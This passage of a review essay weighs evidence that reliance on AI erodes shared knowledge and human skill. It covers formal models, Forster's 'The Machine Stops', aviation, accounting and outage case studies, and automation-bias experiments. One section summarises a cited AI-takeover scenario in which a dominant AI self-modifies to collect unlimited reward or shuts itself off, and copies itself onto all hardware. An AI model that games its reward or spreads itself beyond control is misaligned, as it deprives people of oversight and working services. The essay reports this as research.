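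That result depends heavily on the assumption that personal advice is useless without general knowledge. A patient who takes the right tablet gets better whether or not anyone nearby understands pharmacology. Someone must still notice when the disease changes and the tablet stops working, but the argument would be much weaker if AI systems could do that too. The assumption fits work where people combine AI advice with their own judgement better than work where they simply follow it.

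If welfare peaks at some level of AI accuracy, a regulator might want to keep AI from exceeding that level. Acemoglu and colleagues consider "garbling", or adding random noise to AI recommendations so that people still have a reason to learn. Under the best policy in their model, the regulator first suppresses the recommendations completely while people rebuild the stock of general knowledge, then permits them with a permanent cap on accuracy. A community that starts with enough knowledge can skip the suppression phase.

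The case for this policy is weaker than the proof suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so a temporary ban does not lower welfare in their calculation, however long it lasts. But a ten-year ban would harm patients who went without good advice during that time. The safety margin is also small. In very large communities where a sudden collapse is possible, the ideal accuracy is at least 80% of the level that destroys all general knowledge, so a regulator who set the cap 25% too high would cause the collapse.

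Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that countries leading in AI have little interest in an international cap. They think limits could work within individual professions, some of which already have rules about how their members give advice. The MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, also published a plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), which presents the cap as one of several options for reducing reliance on AI.

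Sharing human knowledge more widely is a more practical remedy. In the model, sharing raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy, and a country can improve its own journals, open repositories and professional networks without waiting for a treaty. But the returns diminish quickly. In large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the AI accuracy they can tolerate by roughly the same amount.

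*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves what people learn. Replacing several specialised systems with one global system also worsens learning about at least one subject. A single chatbot that everybody consults may therefore be a poor substitute for many separate professional communities.

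### Experts who teach, and people who check

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone is alike and nobody produces general knowledge on purpose. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real communities contain older experts whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. Robbins compares them with grandmothers in evolutionary anthropology, who, past their own childbearing years, help younger relatives survive. A senior surgeon who trains juniors does not stop because AI gives good advice about individual patients. If even a few such people keep contributing, the stock of general knowledge can no longer settle at zero.

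Robbins is right about the mathematics, but a steady inflow only keeps the stock above zero, and more accurate AI still shrinks it. Never-skilling could also leave a profession short of such experts a generation later. Given Robbins's objection, a total collapse is less likely in the next few decades than in the long run.

Baumann, Akçay and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. They assume that AI systems get worse as they train on the output of earlier systems. In their model, people choose between doing the work themselves, using AI and not working at all, and the spread of AI can leave them worse off than before AI existed.

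Acemoglu and colleagues keep the AI's accuracy fixed, so its advice loses value only because people no longer have the general knowledge to use it. Kallel and El Louadi blur the difference between advice getting worse and people becoming less able to use it when they treat a decline in the quality of AI advice as the theory's most distinctive prediction. If AI advice is still excellent in twenty years, that will be evidence against the model of Baumann and colleagues but not against that of Acemoglu and colleagues.

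Another line of work starts from Rogers' paradox, a result in the theory of social learning. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, but in a changing world copiers depend on other people to keep the information up to date, so the spread of copying need not make a population better off. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can also copy an AI system that tracks the population's average. The paradox persists unless people relearn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. This remedy is gentler than garbling, but it requires that people can tell when an answer has failed.

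### Does a proof that few people can follow add to human knowledge?

In their basic model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. In 2026 this proved false in at least one field, mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and had also written it out in full in Lean, as Computational Complexity noted in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

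Acemoglu and colleagues had allowed for such cases in an extension of their model. They use "synthetic data" to mean knowledge that AI generates without human effort. They say this knowledge can be new in formal proof checking, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. In the equation for how general knowledge changes over time, they add AI's contribution to that of humans. Any positive contribution from AI keeps general knowledge above zero, but more accurate AI advice still reduces it by discouraging human effort. They conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data cannot fully replace human work.

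The earlier example shows why that condition matters. With Σ² at 0.1, people kept the stock at 5 by adding 5 units each generation. If AI added those 5 units instead, the stock would stay at 5 even if everybody stopped learning. Acemoglu and colleagues also hold the machine's contribution constant as its advice improves, although systems that give better advice will probably discover more too. In Kallel and El Louadi's model, the contribution grows with accuracy, so better AI can increase general knowledge.

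Whether the Riemann proof adds to human knowledge depends on what people need the knowledge for. Mathematicians had published many theorems that depended on the hypothesis being true, and they can now rely on those theorems without reading the proof. The proof is therefore a full contribution by the model's measure, which is how accurately people can predict a fact that matters to everybody.

The claimed proof has so far added much less to mathematicians' understanding of why the hypothesis is true, which is what would help them with the next problem. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects people to need years to distil the ideas.

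Within two days, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had drafted a 265-page guide, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The guide relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove, so a reader cannot yet follow the whole argument from it. Rubinstein wrote it with the help of three AI systems. This supports another point made by Kallel and El Louadi, that AI may reduce the effort people make but increase the knowledge they share from each hour of effort, because it makes explanations easier to write.

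People also had to know what the computer was checking. Experts in number theory had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library, and volunteers compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proved. If nobody could read the statement, people would learn very little from the certificate. So a community can use a proof it does not understand only if some people understand what the proof is meant to show.

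Mathematics is an unusually easy case for machine-made knowledge because Lean can check proofs and theorems do not go out of date. No computer can check a diagnosis or a housing policy in the same way. If nothing changes between generations, Σ² is zero and the stock of knowledge in the law of motion can never fall. The proofs refute the assumption that AI adds nothing, but they are weak evidence about medicine, finance or law, where knowledge needs constant renewal.

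If AI came to sustain general knowledge in those fields too, the stock of knowledge would no longer collapse when people stopped learning, but society would also need people's thinking less. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence under those conditions.

### A model of fading skill

Park and colleagues leave shared knowledge aside and follow the ability of people who delegate work to AI. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. Skill changes over time according to this equation:

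dH/dt = α(H+ε)(1−H)(1−D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens at rate α and only on the share of tasks people still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning is slow for beginners, because people build new skill on existing skill, and slow again near full competence, because little is left to learn. The small number ε stands for what people can relearn from teachers or books once their skill is gone. The second part is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

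A second equation governs delegation. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate. As skill fades, the gap widens and people delegate still more. Better AI thus undermines human skill. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

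The skill equation is easiest to understand with delegation held fixed and ε set to zero. Skill is then steady when learning equals forgetting, which happens at

H = 1 − (β/α)·D/(1−D)

or at zero, if this formula gives a negative number. Only the ratio of forgetting to learning matters. With a ratio of 0.4, someone who delegates half the work keeps a skill of 0.6. At 60% delegation skill settles at 0.4, and at 70% it is down to 0.07. From about 71% nothing is left. Going from 50% to 60% costs 0.2 of skill, while going from 60% to 70% costs 0.33, so a person who had delegated more and more without much harm could be badly surprised by the next step.

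| Share of tasks delegated | β/α = 0.1 | β/α = 0.25 | β/α = 0.4 | β/α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the effect of a rule that people must do 20% of their tasks without AI. At 80% delegation, D/(1−D) is 4, so some skill survives only if β/α is below 0.25. Keeping half of full competence would require a ratio of 0.125 or less. The same quota could therefore preserve a skill that fades slowly, such as riding a bicycle, but fail to preserve one that people forget quickly and relearn slowly.

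Park and colleagues also consider the hopeful reply that people can spend the time they save on something else. In a version of the model with two skills, people who stop practising one and spend all the freed time on the other end up slightly more capable overall. This gain lasts only while AI is good at one skill and poor at the other, and people lose both skills once AI is good at both.

### What supports the skill model

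Park and colleagues fit skill curves to four cases: a school trial with a chatbot, a study of colonoscopy, people using satellite navigation, and airline pilots. For each case, they take one measured decline and calculate the forgetting rate that would produce it. A single measurement cannot test the shape of a curve, since a straight line through the same point would fit equally well. They also leave out the learning term, so the fits provide no evidence about the balance between learning and forgetting on which the worked example depends.

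Park and colleagues have more data for school mathematics, with 102 average scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The curve fits closely, but they use the share of people with internet access because the data contain no measure of delegation to AI, and the scores end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Internet access rose almost everywhere in those years, while much else that could affect schools also changed. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average score fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and by another 17 between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Scores also differ more between countries than over time, and the equation needs a starting level for each country, so part of the close fit may reflect where each country began.

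The school fit gives α = 0.013 and β = 0.004, a ratio of about 0.31. In the simplified case, people would have to keep about 24% of tasks for themselves to retain any skill, so a 20% rule would fail. But the estimate of α is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.038. Across that interval, with β unchanged, a 20% rule could leave people with a skill level anywhere from 0 to 0.58. A school or hospital therefore cannot use these numbers to decide how much practice to require.

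Park and colleagues get a more favourable result from a simulation of 100 people with random variation and a β/α of 0.6. Skill ends at 0.305 with a 20% rule and at 0.159 without one. Some skill probably survives because they assume that AI can do only about 70% of tasks. They describe the result as preserving 92% more capability, which is true relative to the very low figure without the rule, but the simulated people start at 0.8 and still lose more than 60% of their skill with the rule.

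The simulation also produces the paper's best-known claim, that skill collapses once AI capability (K) passes about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert. The equations alone do not produce this threshold, because in them a fully skilled population that does not delegate stays stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain that random variation in the simulation pushes some people into dependence earlier. The starting point must also matter, because when they started the equations with a skill of 0.95 and almost no delegation, skill stayed high for every K below 1, whereas the simulation starts with a skill of 0.8 and 10% of tasks delegated.

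Park and colleagues place real systems on this scale by dividing AI scores on professional exams and coding tests by expert scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. But a system that passes a medical exam cannot necessarily do a doctor's job. They also call the threshold a hypothesis and accept that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the sudden collapse.

A more basic problem is that their equation does not support their claim that lost skill is nearly impossible to recover. They write that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, and that raising skill from 0 to 0.5 would take about 2,000 units of time. Solving the equation with their own values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and no delegation) gives about 92 units, because learning starts very slowly but speeds up as skill returns. Forgetting takes a similar amount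 of time. At β = 0.03 and full delegation, skill takes about 100 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.04.

People stay dependent in this model because the AI is better than they are, so they keep delegating to it. If the AI disappeared, they would have to practise, and their skill would return. Park and colleagues find a mild version of this effect in their simulation, where people end up with a skill of 0.346 if the AI fails a quarter of the time and 0.127 if it never fails. But the simulation includes only the practice that failures force on people, not the harm that failures cause. A hospital that loses its AI still has to treat patients while its staff relearn. How fast they can relearn depends on ε, which in practice means whether anyone kept the manuals and can still teach.

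## "The Machine Stops" and case reports of automation failing

The best-known account of what happens when people lose a machine they depend on is a work of fiction, *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909). In it, a worldwide system called the Machine supplies everything people need until it fails and nobody can repair it. The story describes a chain of causes in enough detail to compare with real failures, though it is not evidence about real machines.

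### From comfort to collapse

In "The Machine Stops", the decline begins with isolation. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons bring food, music, baths and medicine. Vashti, a lecturer, knows several thousand people but can go months without meeting one face to face. When her son Kuno asks her to visit him on the other side of the world, the tunnel outside her door frightens her into turning back on her first attempt. People are also physically weak, partly because their society kills babies who look likely to grow up strong.

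In "The Machine Stops", isolated people get their knowledge second-hand. A celebrated lecturer tells an audience to "beware of first-hand ideas" and to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, so almost nobody can check a lecture against the world. A few lecturers complain about losing access to their subject, but they soon give in when they find that a talk on the sea compiled from older talks is just as stimulating.

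People then come to revere the Machine they depend on. Every room contains the Book of the Machine, a manual listing which button to press for any need, and Vashti kisses her copy. In time people pray to the Machine openly, and anyone who refuses risks Homelessness, death by exposure to the surface air. The original engineers left full directions, and each of their successors mastered a portion, but by then "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

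This does not matter at first, because a system called the Mending Apparatus repairs the Machine automatically. Taylor and Dorin (2018) describe it in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* as an early image of a self-maintaining machine. They also note that Forster was influenced by the novelist Samuel Butler, who feared in 1872 that people who relied on ever better machines would degenerate.

When the Mending Apparatus begins to fail, the first signs are trivial. The music has odd sighs in it, the artificial fruit is mouldy, and the bath water stinks. Vashti complains to the committee in charge of repairs, which promises to fix the music shortly. She then learns that she can complain about the committee only through the committee. After a while she hears the sighs as part of the melody. Then beds all over the world stop appearing, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself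 needs repair. The public responds with sympathy and agrees to wait.

People think of relearning how the Machine works only after the light has dimmed and the air has become foul. The people of Sumatra are asked to study the central power station, which is in France. Soon afterwards the communication system stops everywhere without warning, the light and air fail, and the underground population dies, leaving only the exiles on the surface. Nobody planned the collapse, and the Machine is not malicious.

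### What such a breakdown needs

Forster's collapse depends on four conditions, all of which hold at the same time:

1. Many people depend on one system, so it fails for all of them together and no unaffected neighbour can help.
2. Nobody still knows how to repair it.
3. People have no fallback capacity, so they cannot do the work another way.
4. The failure lasts longer than the reserves, such as stored food, fuel or money.

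The fourth condition usually depends on the others. For example, a town's waterworks might hold three days of treated water and use software to control the chemicals. If the software fails and the supplier restores it within a day, residents notice nothing. If the supplier has gone out of business and the staff need two weeks to learn to run the plant by hand, the taps run dry on the fourth day. If two older engineers can run it by hand the next day, losing the supplier hardly matters. A society therefore does not need to prevent every failure if it can still repair the system or do the work another way.

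In Forster's story, a power station in France serves cities on every continent, and the authorities have abolished the equipment people would need to leave. Real infrastructure has more independent parts, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply counting backups, because several that look separate may rely on the same power or communications and fail together. They add that a society can keep its equipment and experts but still be unable to get them where they are needed.

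*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) suggests how a company could lose its repair knowledge and fallback capacity without noticing. When AI produces work that looks like the work of skilled staff, managers conclude that it has replaced the staff's abilities too, and hire less. The company may produce as much as before, so its production figures might not reveal that it is losing the people who could diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Rohde draws this mechanism from existing studies, mainly of software development, and does not measure how often it occurs.

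### Powerless while the machines work

Gradual disempowerment in the strict sense does not require a malfunction. People in the story lack control even while the Machine works properly. Vashti finds her bed too large, but beds are the same size all over the world and changing one would mean altering the whole Machine. Kuno asks to become a father, and the authorities refuse. If the Mending Apparatus had never failed, people would have stayed comfortable and powerless indefinitely.

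Breakdown and disempowerment call for different precautions. Stored food and paper records help people survive a breakdown, but they do not give anyone a say in how the system runs. The two problems overlap when people want to switch a system off. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down and still find this too disruptive, because essential services rely on it. For example, a hospital that cannot treat patients without its AI supplier is in a poor position to refuse the supplier's new terms. People can therefore lose influence because they fear a stoppage, even if the system never stops. Independent fallback systems, experienced staff and a rehearsed changeover make switching off less disruptive, so they protect people's influence as well as their safety.

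In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe five ways in which a takeover by very advanced AI could end in disaster. In the fifth, an extreme case of dependence, the AI stops working. By then it makes all the important decisions and has replaced today's machines with robot factories and specialised computers that people cannot operate or maintain. It might stop because it has modified itself to collect unlimited reward without doing its job, or because it expects the future to be worse than nothing and switches itself off. People would then have to rebuild with their own labour and recover what technology they could, possibly from a primitive level and amid violent conflict.

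Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would survive this scenario. They note that an AI that stopped on its first day would do no harm, so the danger comes from the dependence that builds up over time. They give formulas for human survival in the other four scenarios but not in this one, and they do not estimate its probability.

They also predict that one AI system may eventually dominate the rest, because its owners or the system itself can copy it onto all available hardware. The first of the four conditions depends on this prediction, because if several independent systems survived, people could use one to help repair another.

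### Air France 447

Real failures can test parts of Forster's chain on a smaller scale. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened next.

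On Air France 447, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. According to the passages quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the speed readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law. In that mode the computers no longer prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the speed. One copilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled.

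A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot referred to it, and the nose stayed too high. AeroSafety World (2012) reported that the aircraft went from its cruising height of 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, and everyone on board died. The airspeed readings had become valid again within about a minute of the first fault, but the crew were still confused when the aircraft became too low to recover.

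The aircraft had two qualified pilots and a written procedure for unreliable airspeed, so in principle the crew could take over when the automation failed. But the BEA found that the copilots had received no training at high altitude in that procedure or in flying by hand. They may never have had the skill they needed, which makes the crash a better example of never-skilling than of deskilling. The airline's training programme was as much to blame for this as the autopilot.

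The first two conditions did not hold, because the fault affected one aircraft and engineers knew how to fix it. Airbus and Air France had recognised the weakness of the probes and begun replacing them two days before the crash, according to AVweb. The European regulator had studied earlier cases of icing and confirmed that the failure was serious, but decided not to make replacement compulsory. That decision is the closest parallel to the stage in Forster's story when people put up with small faults, although the regulator had at least examined the problem. The case also supports the warning about counting backups, because ice could block all three of the aircraft's pitot probes at once.

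### What pilots forget

One crash cannot show which skills pilots generally lose. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

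The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks, which suggests that supervising a machine attentively may preserve some skill. But this is only a correlation, and those pilots may have differed from the others in other ways. The study also had no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown for years without automation, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost because of it.

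In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies that airlines routinely practise, including a stall. The pilots reacted promptly and much like one another when an emergency came in the form familiar from training, but more slowly and in widely different ways when it came unexpectedly. A pilot who passes a scheduled test may therefore still struggle when the same problem arises without warning on a real flight. Staff at a hospital or bank that announces its emergency drills in advance may have the same difficulty.

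### Accountants without their software

The best-documented case of an office losing an ability comes from a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied what happened when the company stopped using a program that handled fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and Finnish companies can record the loss differently in their accounts and in their tax returns, so they have to track the difference from year to year. The program did this automatically and filled in the tax forms.

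The 2018 paper gives the period of use as more than a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer study of the same company based on 25 interviews, gives it as seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

The accountants trusted the program because it worked. Neither auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports. It could display the logic behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked. One of them stopped paying attention in training sessions on new tax rules, since an update to the program would deal with the changes. The accountants also largely stopped checking the finished reports, although they were legally responsible for them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the program, they paid less attention to the task and forgot more of it, which would have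 made doing it by hand still harder.

In 2015 managers decided to move everything onto one standard accounting system, which lacked these functions. The accountants could not say exactly what the new system needed, because they did not know everything the old one did. One neglected function allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax returns to particular assets. According to one accountant, people had called it a "luxury feature" and left it out, and about a year passed before anyone noticed that nobody was making the allocations. The company had tried to guard against such ignorance by appointing one expert user to keep the others informed, but that person disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

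The team had therefore lost the knowledge needed for repairs and had no fallback. But the errors did not need to be fixed immediately, and the knowledge was still available elsewhere. The accountants studied the regulations, took courses run by the chamber of commerce and hired the old supplier's consultants for the hardest cases. They copied the layout of the old tax reports into a spreadsheet and checked new calculations against old records, which they could still open. They also wrote manuals so that colleagues could learn the process.

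Their manager came to value the understanding they had recovered, but still regretted the decision and favored more automation because the manual work took so much time. For a task this tedious, depending on software may be reasonable if the firm knows how hard it would be to stop. This company had full authority to switch its program off, but learned how hard stopping would be only after it had done so.

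The evidence is limited, as the 2018 study found only three employees who had used both systems. One had forgotten how to do the work, and another had never learned it. Nobody had tested their skills before the program arrived, so the researchers had to rely on what people remembered.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses "capability debris" to mean human ability that stays lost after an organisation withdraws an AI system, and argues that managers often wrongly expect this ability to return without effort. The Finnish case supports this argument, but Frimpong cites it, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The program in that case was also specialised accounting software, which did a far narrower job than today's AI systems.

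### When a shared service fails

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Flight 447 and the accounting team each involved one organisation, but this fault was in a shared product and affected organisations around the world within hours. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis (2024) traced the crashes to a mismatch in the software, which looked for 21 inputs when it had only 20. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. The disruption was disproportionately large because many of these machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services.

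CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But computers that kept crashing could not download the correction, so technicians often had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file. Encrypted machines also required a recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected type of software was running again.

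Some fallbacks worked, such as handwritten boarding passes at several airports. Delta Air Lines struggled for longer and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the number of changes. Delta still had aircraft and pilots but could not match them up quickly enough. This is the coordination failure that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, on the scale of one company.

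AI services fail too. On 10 June 2025 many requests to ChatGPT went unanswered or returned errors for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine update that had cut many of its servers off from the network. Most users could wait, do the work themselves or try another chatbot, which suggests that their dependence was still limited in mid-2025. A company that has since built its daily operations around AI agents and dismissed the staff who used to do the work may be less able to cope with a similar outage.

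### Why people recovered

The table compares the cases with the four conditions.

| Case | Many people relied on one system | Repair knowledge had gone | No working fallback | Failure outlasted reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster's story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air France 447 | No | No | Yes, in the cockpit | Yes |
| Accounting team | No | Only inside the team | Yes, at first | No |
| CrowdStrike outage | Yes | No | In some organisations | For some services |
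| ChatGPT outage | Yes | No | No, for most users | Rarely |

In every real case, people who understood the system were still working outside the part that had failed. CrowdStrike's engineers could find their own mistake, and the accountants could pay their old supplier for help. Nobody could save the passengers of Flight 447, but the rest of the aviation industry kept working. Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later, and airlines replaced probes and changed their training. In Forster's story, the only people outside are the exiles, who cannot help in time.

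The other advantage was time, since a tax calculation can stay wrong for a year without killing anyone, while the crew of a stalled aircraft has only a few minutes to recover. Staff who rely on AI to control power grids, hospital equipment or weapons have less time to relearn their skills than staff who use it to draft reports, even if both groups have forgotten equally much.

More dependence on AI could make outside help less useful. If a software supplier's engineers needed the same AI service as their customer to diagnose faults, an outage would disable both the customer and the repair team. Switching to a competing AI service would not help if the outage began in a data centre that both services used. But an independent AI system could help inexperienced staff repair a failed one much faster than they could alone. The number of people who have forgotten a task may therefore matter less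 than whether another team or system can still do it when the first one fails.

### The failures that nobody reports

Case reports describe unusual events. At least a dozen flights before Flight 447 had also lost reliable airspeed readings at cruising height, and none crashed. Accident files also leave out the crashes that automation prevented. If autopilots prevented nine crashes for every one they contributed to, the files would contain only the one. For the same reason, we cannot tell from a list of AI outages whether organisations would be safer without AI.

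A single case also often has several causes. Flight 447 might have survived with better probes, high-altitude training, or a different crew response to the warning. Investigators can explain how these causes combined, but they cannot rerun the flight with one of them removed.

Case reports can also miss losses that are common. Frimpong cites a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. Journalists described the bias in detail, but nobody has published an account of how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. Companies have little reason to tell outsiders that their staff no longer understand the work they do.

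Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found their case by chance while interviewing accountants about automation in general. The program had worked well for years, and its reports had satisfied the tax office. If managers had not dropped it, the accountants would probably have kept filing correct returns, and nobody would have had a reason to ask what they had forgotten.

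## Experiments on accepting wrong machine advice

Suppose a doctor reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly and a program reads 90 correctly. Suppose also that the X-rays the program gets wrong are neither harder nor easier for the doctor than the rest. A doctor who always follows the program gets 90 right, but accepts wrong advice on the other 10, 8 of which the doctor would have read correctly alone.

If this doctor cannot tell good advice from bad, following the program every time is still sensible, because the two disagree about 26 X-rays and the program is right about 18 of them. But then nobody catches the 8 errors. In practice, the doctor would probably have caught fewer than 8, because X-rays that a program misreads are often hard for people too. If every clinic in a country uses the same program, they will all tend to make the same mistakes, whereas doctors reading for themselves would make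 different ones and could correct each other.

### How researchers measure the bias

Experimenters can make a machine fail on purpose instead of waiting for a real accident. They ask people to judge a set of cases and give them a machine's advice, some of it deliberately wrong. They then compare the answers with those the same people gave before seeing the advice, or with those of a randomly chosen group that received none. Without this comparison, they could not tell whether someone who gave a wrong answer after wrong advice would have made the same mistake anyway.

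Researchers call it an error of commission when someone follows a machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when someone misses something the machine did not flag. A doctor can avoid an error of omission only by continuing to search unprompted, because there is no advice to reject.

Average accuracy can hide how often people accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, since an aid may raise the average while leading some people to abandon correct answers. Some researchers therefore also report how often people who were initially wrong accept correct advice, and how often people who were initially right reject wrong advice. Someone who always ignores the machine scores 0% on the first rate and 100% on the second, and someone who always follows it scores the reverse.

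### A simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is a classic test of both errors. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, following a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

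Skitka's *Automation*, a detailed report to NASA on the experiment, shows that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the gauges or map would have shown them the mistakes.

On average, these students believed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

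Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7, because the aid helped with 88 of the events. According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. The experiment therefore shows that the aid introduced a new kind of error while improving performance overall. The participants were students earning course credit, who had much less reason than a pilot to check a gauge.

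### Mammograms

Professionals make these errors in their own field too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

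| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, in which case wrong suggestions lowered performance by less than the full difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI was simulated and its error rate artificial. Users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong about 30% of the time.

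Another mammography study tested errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So at least part of the problem was a less thorough search, which a better argument for or against the AI's verdict would not have fixed.

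### Doctors with language models

Unlike a mammography score, a language model's answer can come with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

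That average includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% chose to consult the model. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better alone.

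In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured unaided performance by asking 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each before showing them answers from a system called CORA, with citations to medical sources. CORA ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw its answers. They adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong.

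Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, since physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it.

### Members of the public with language models

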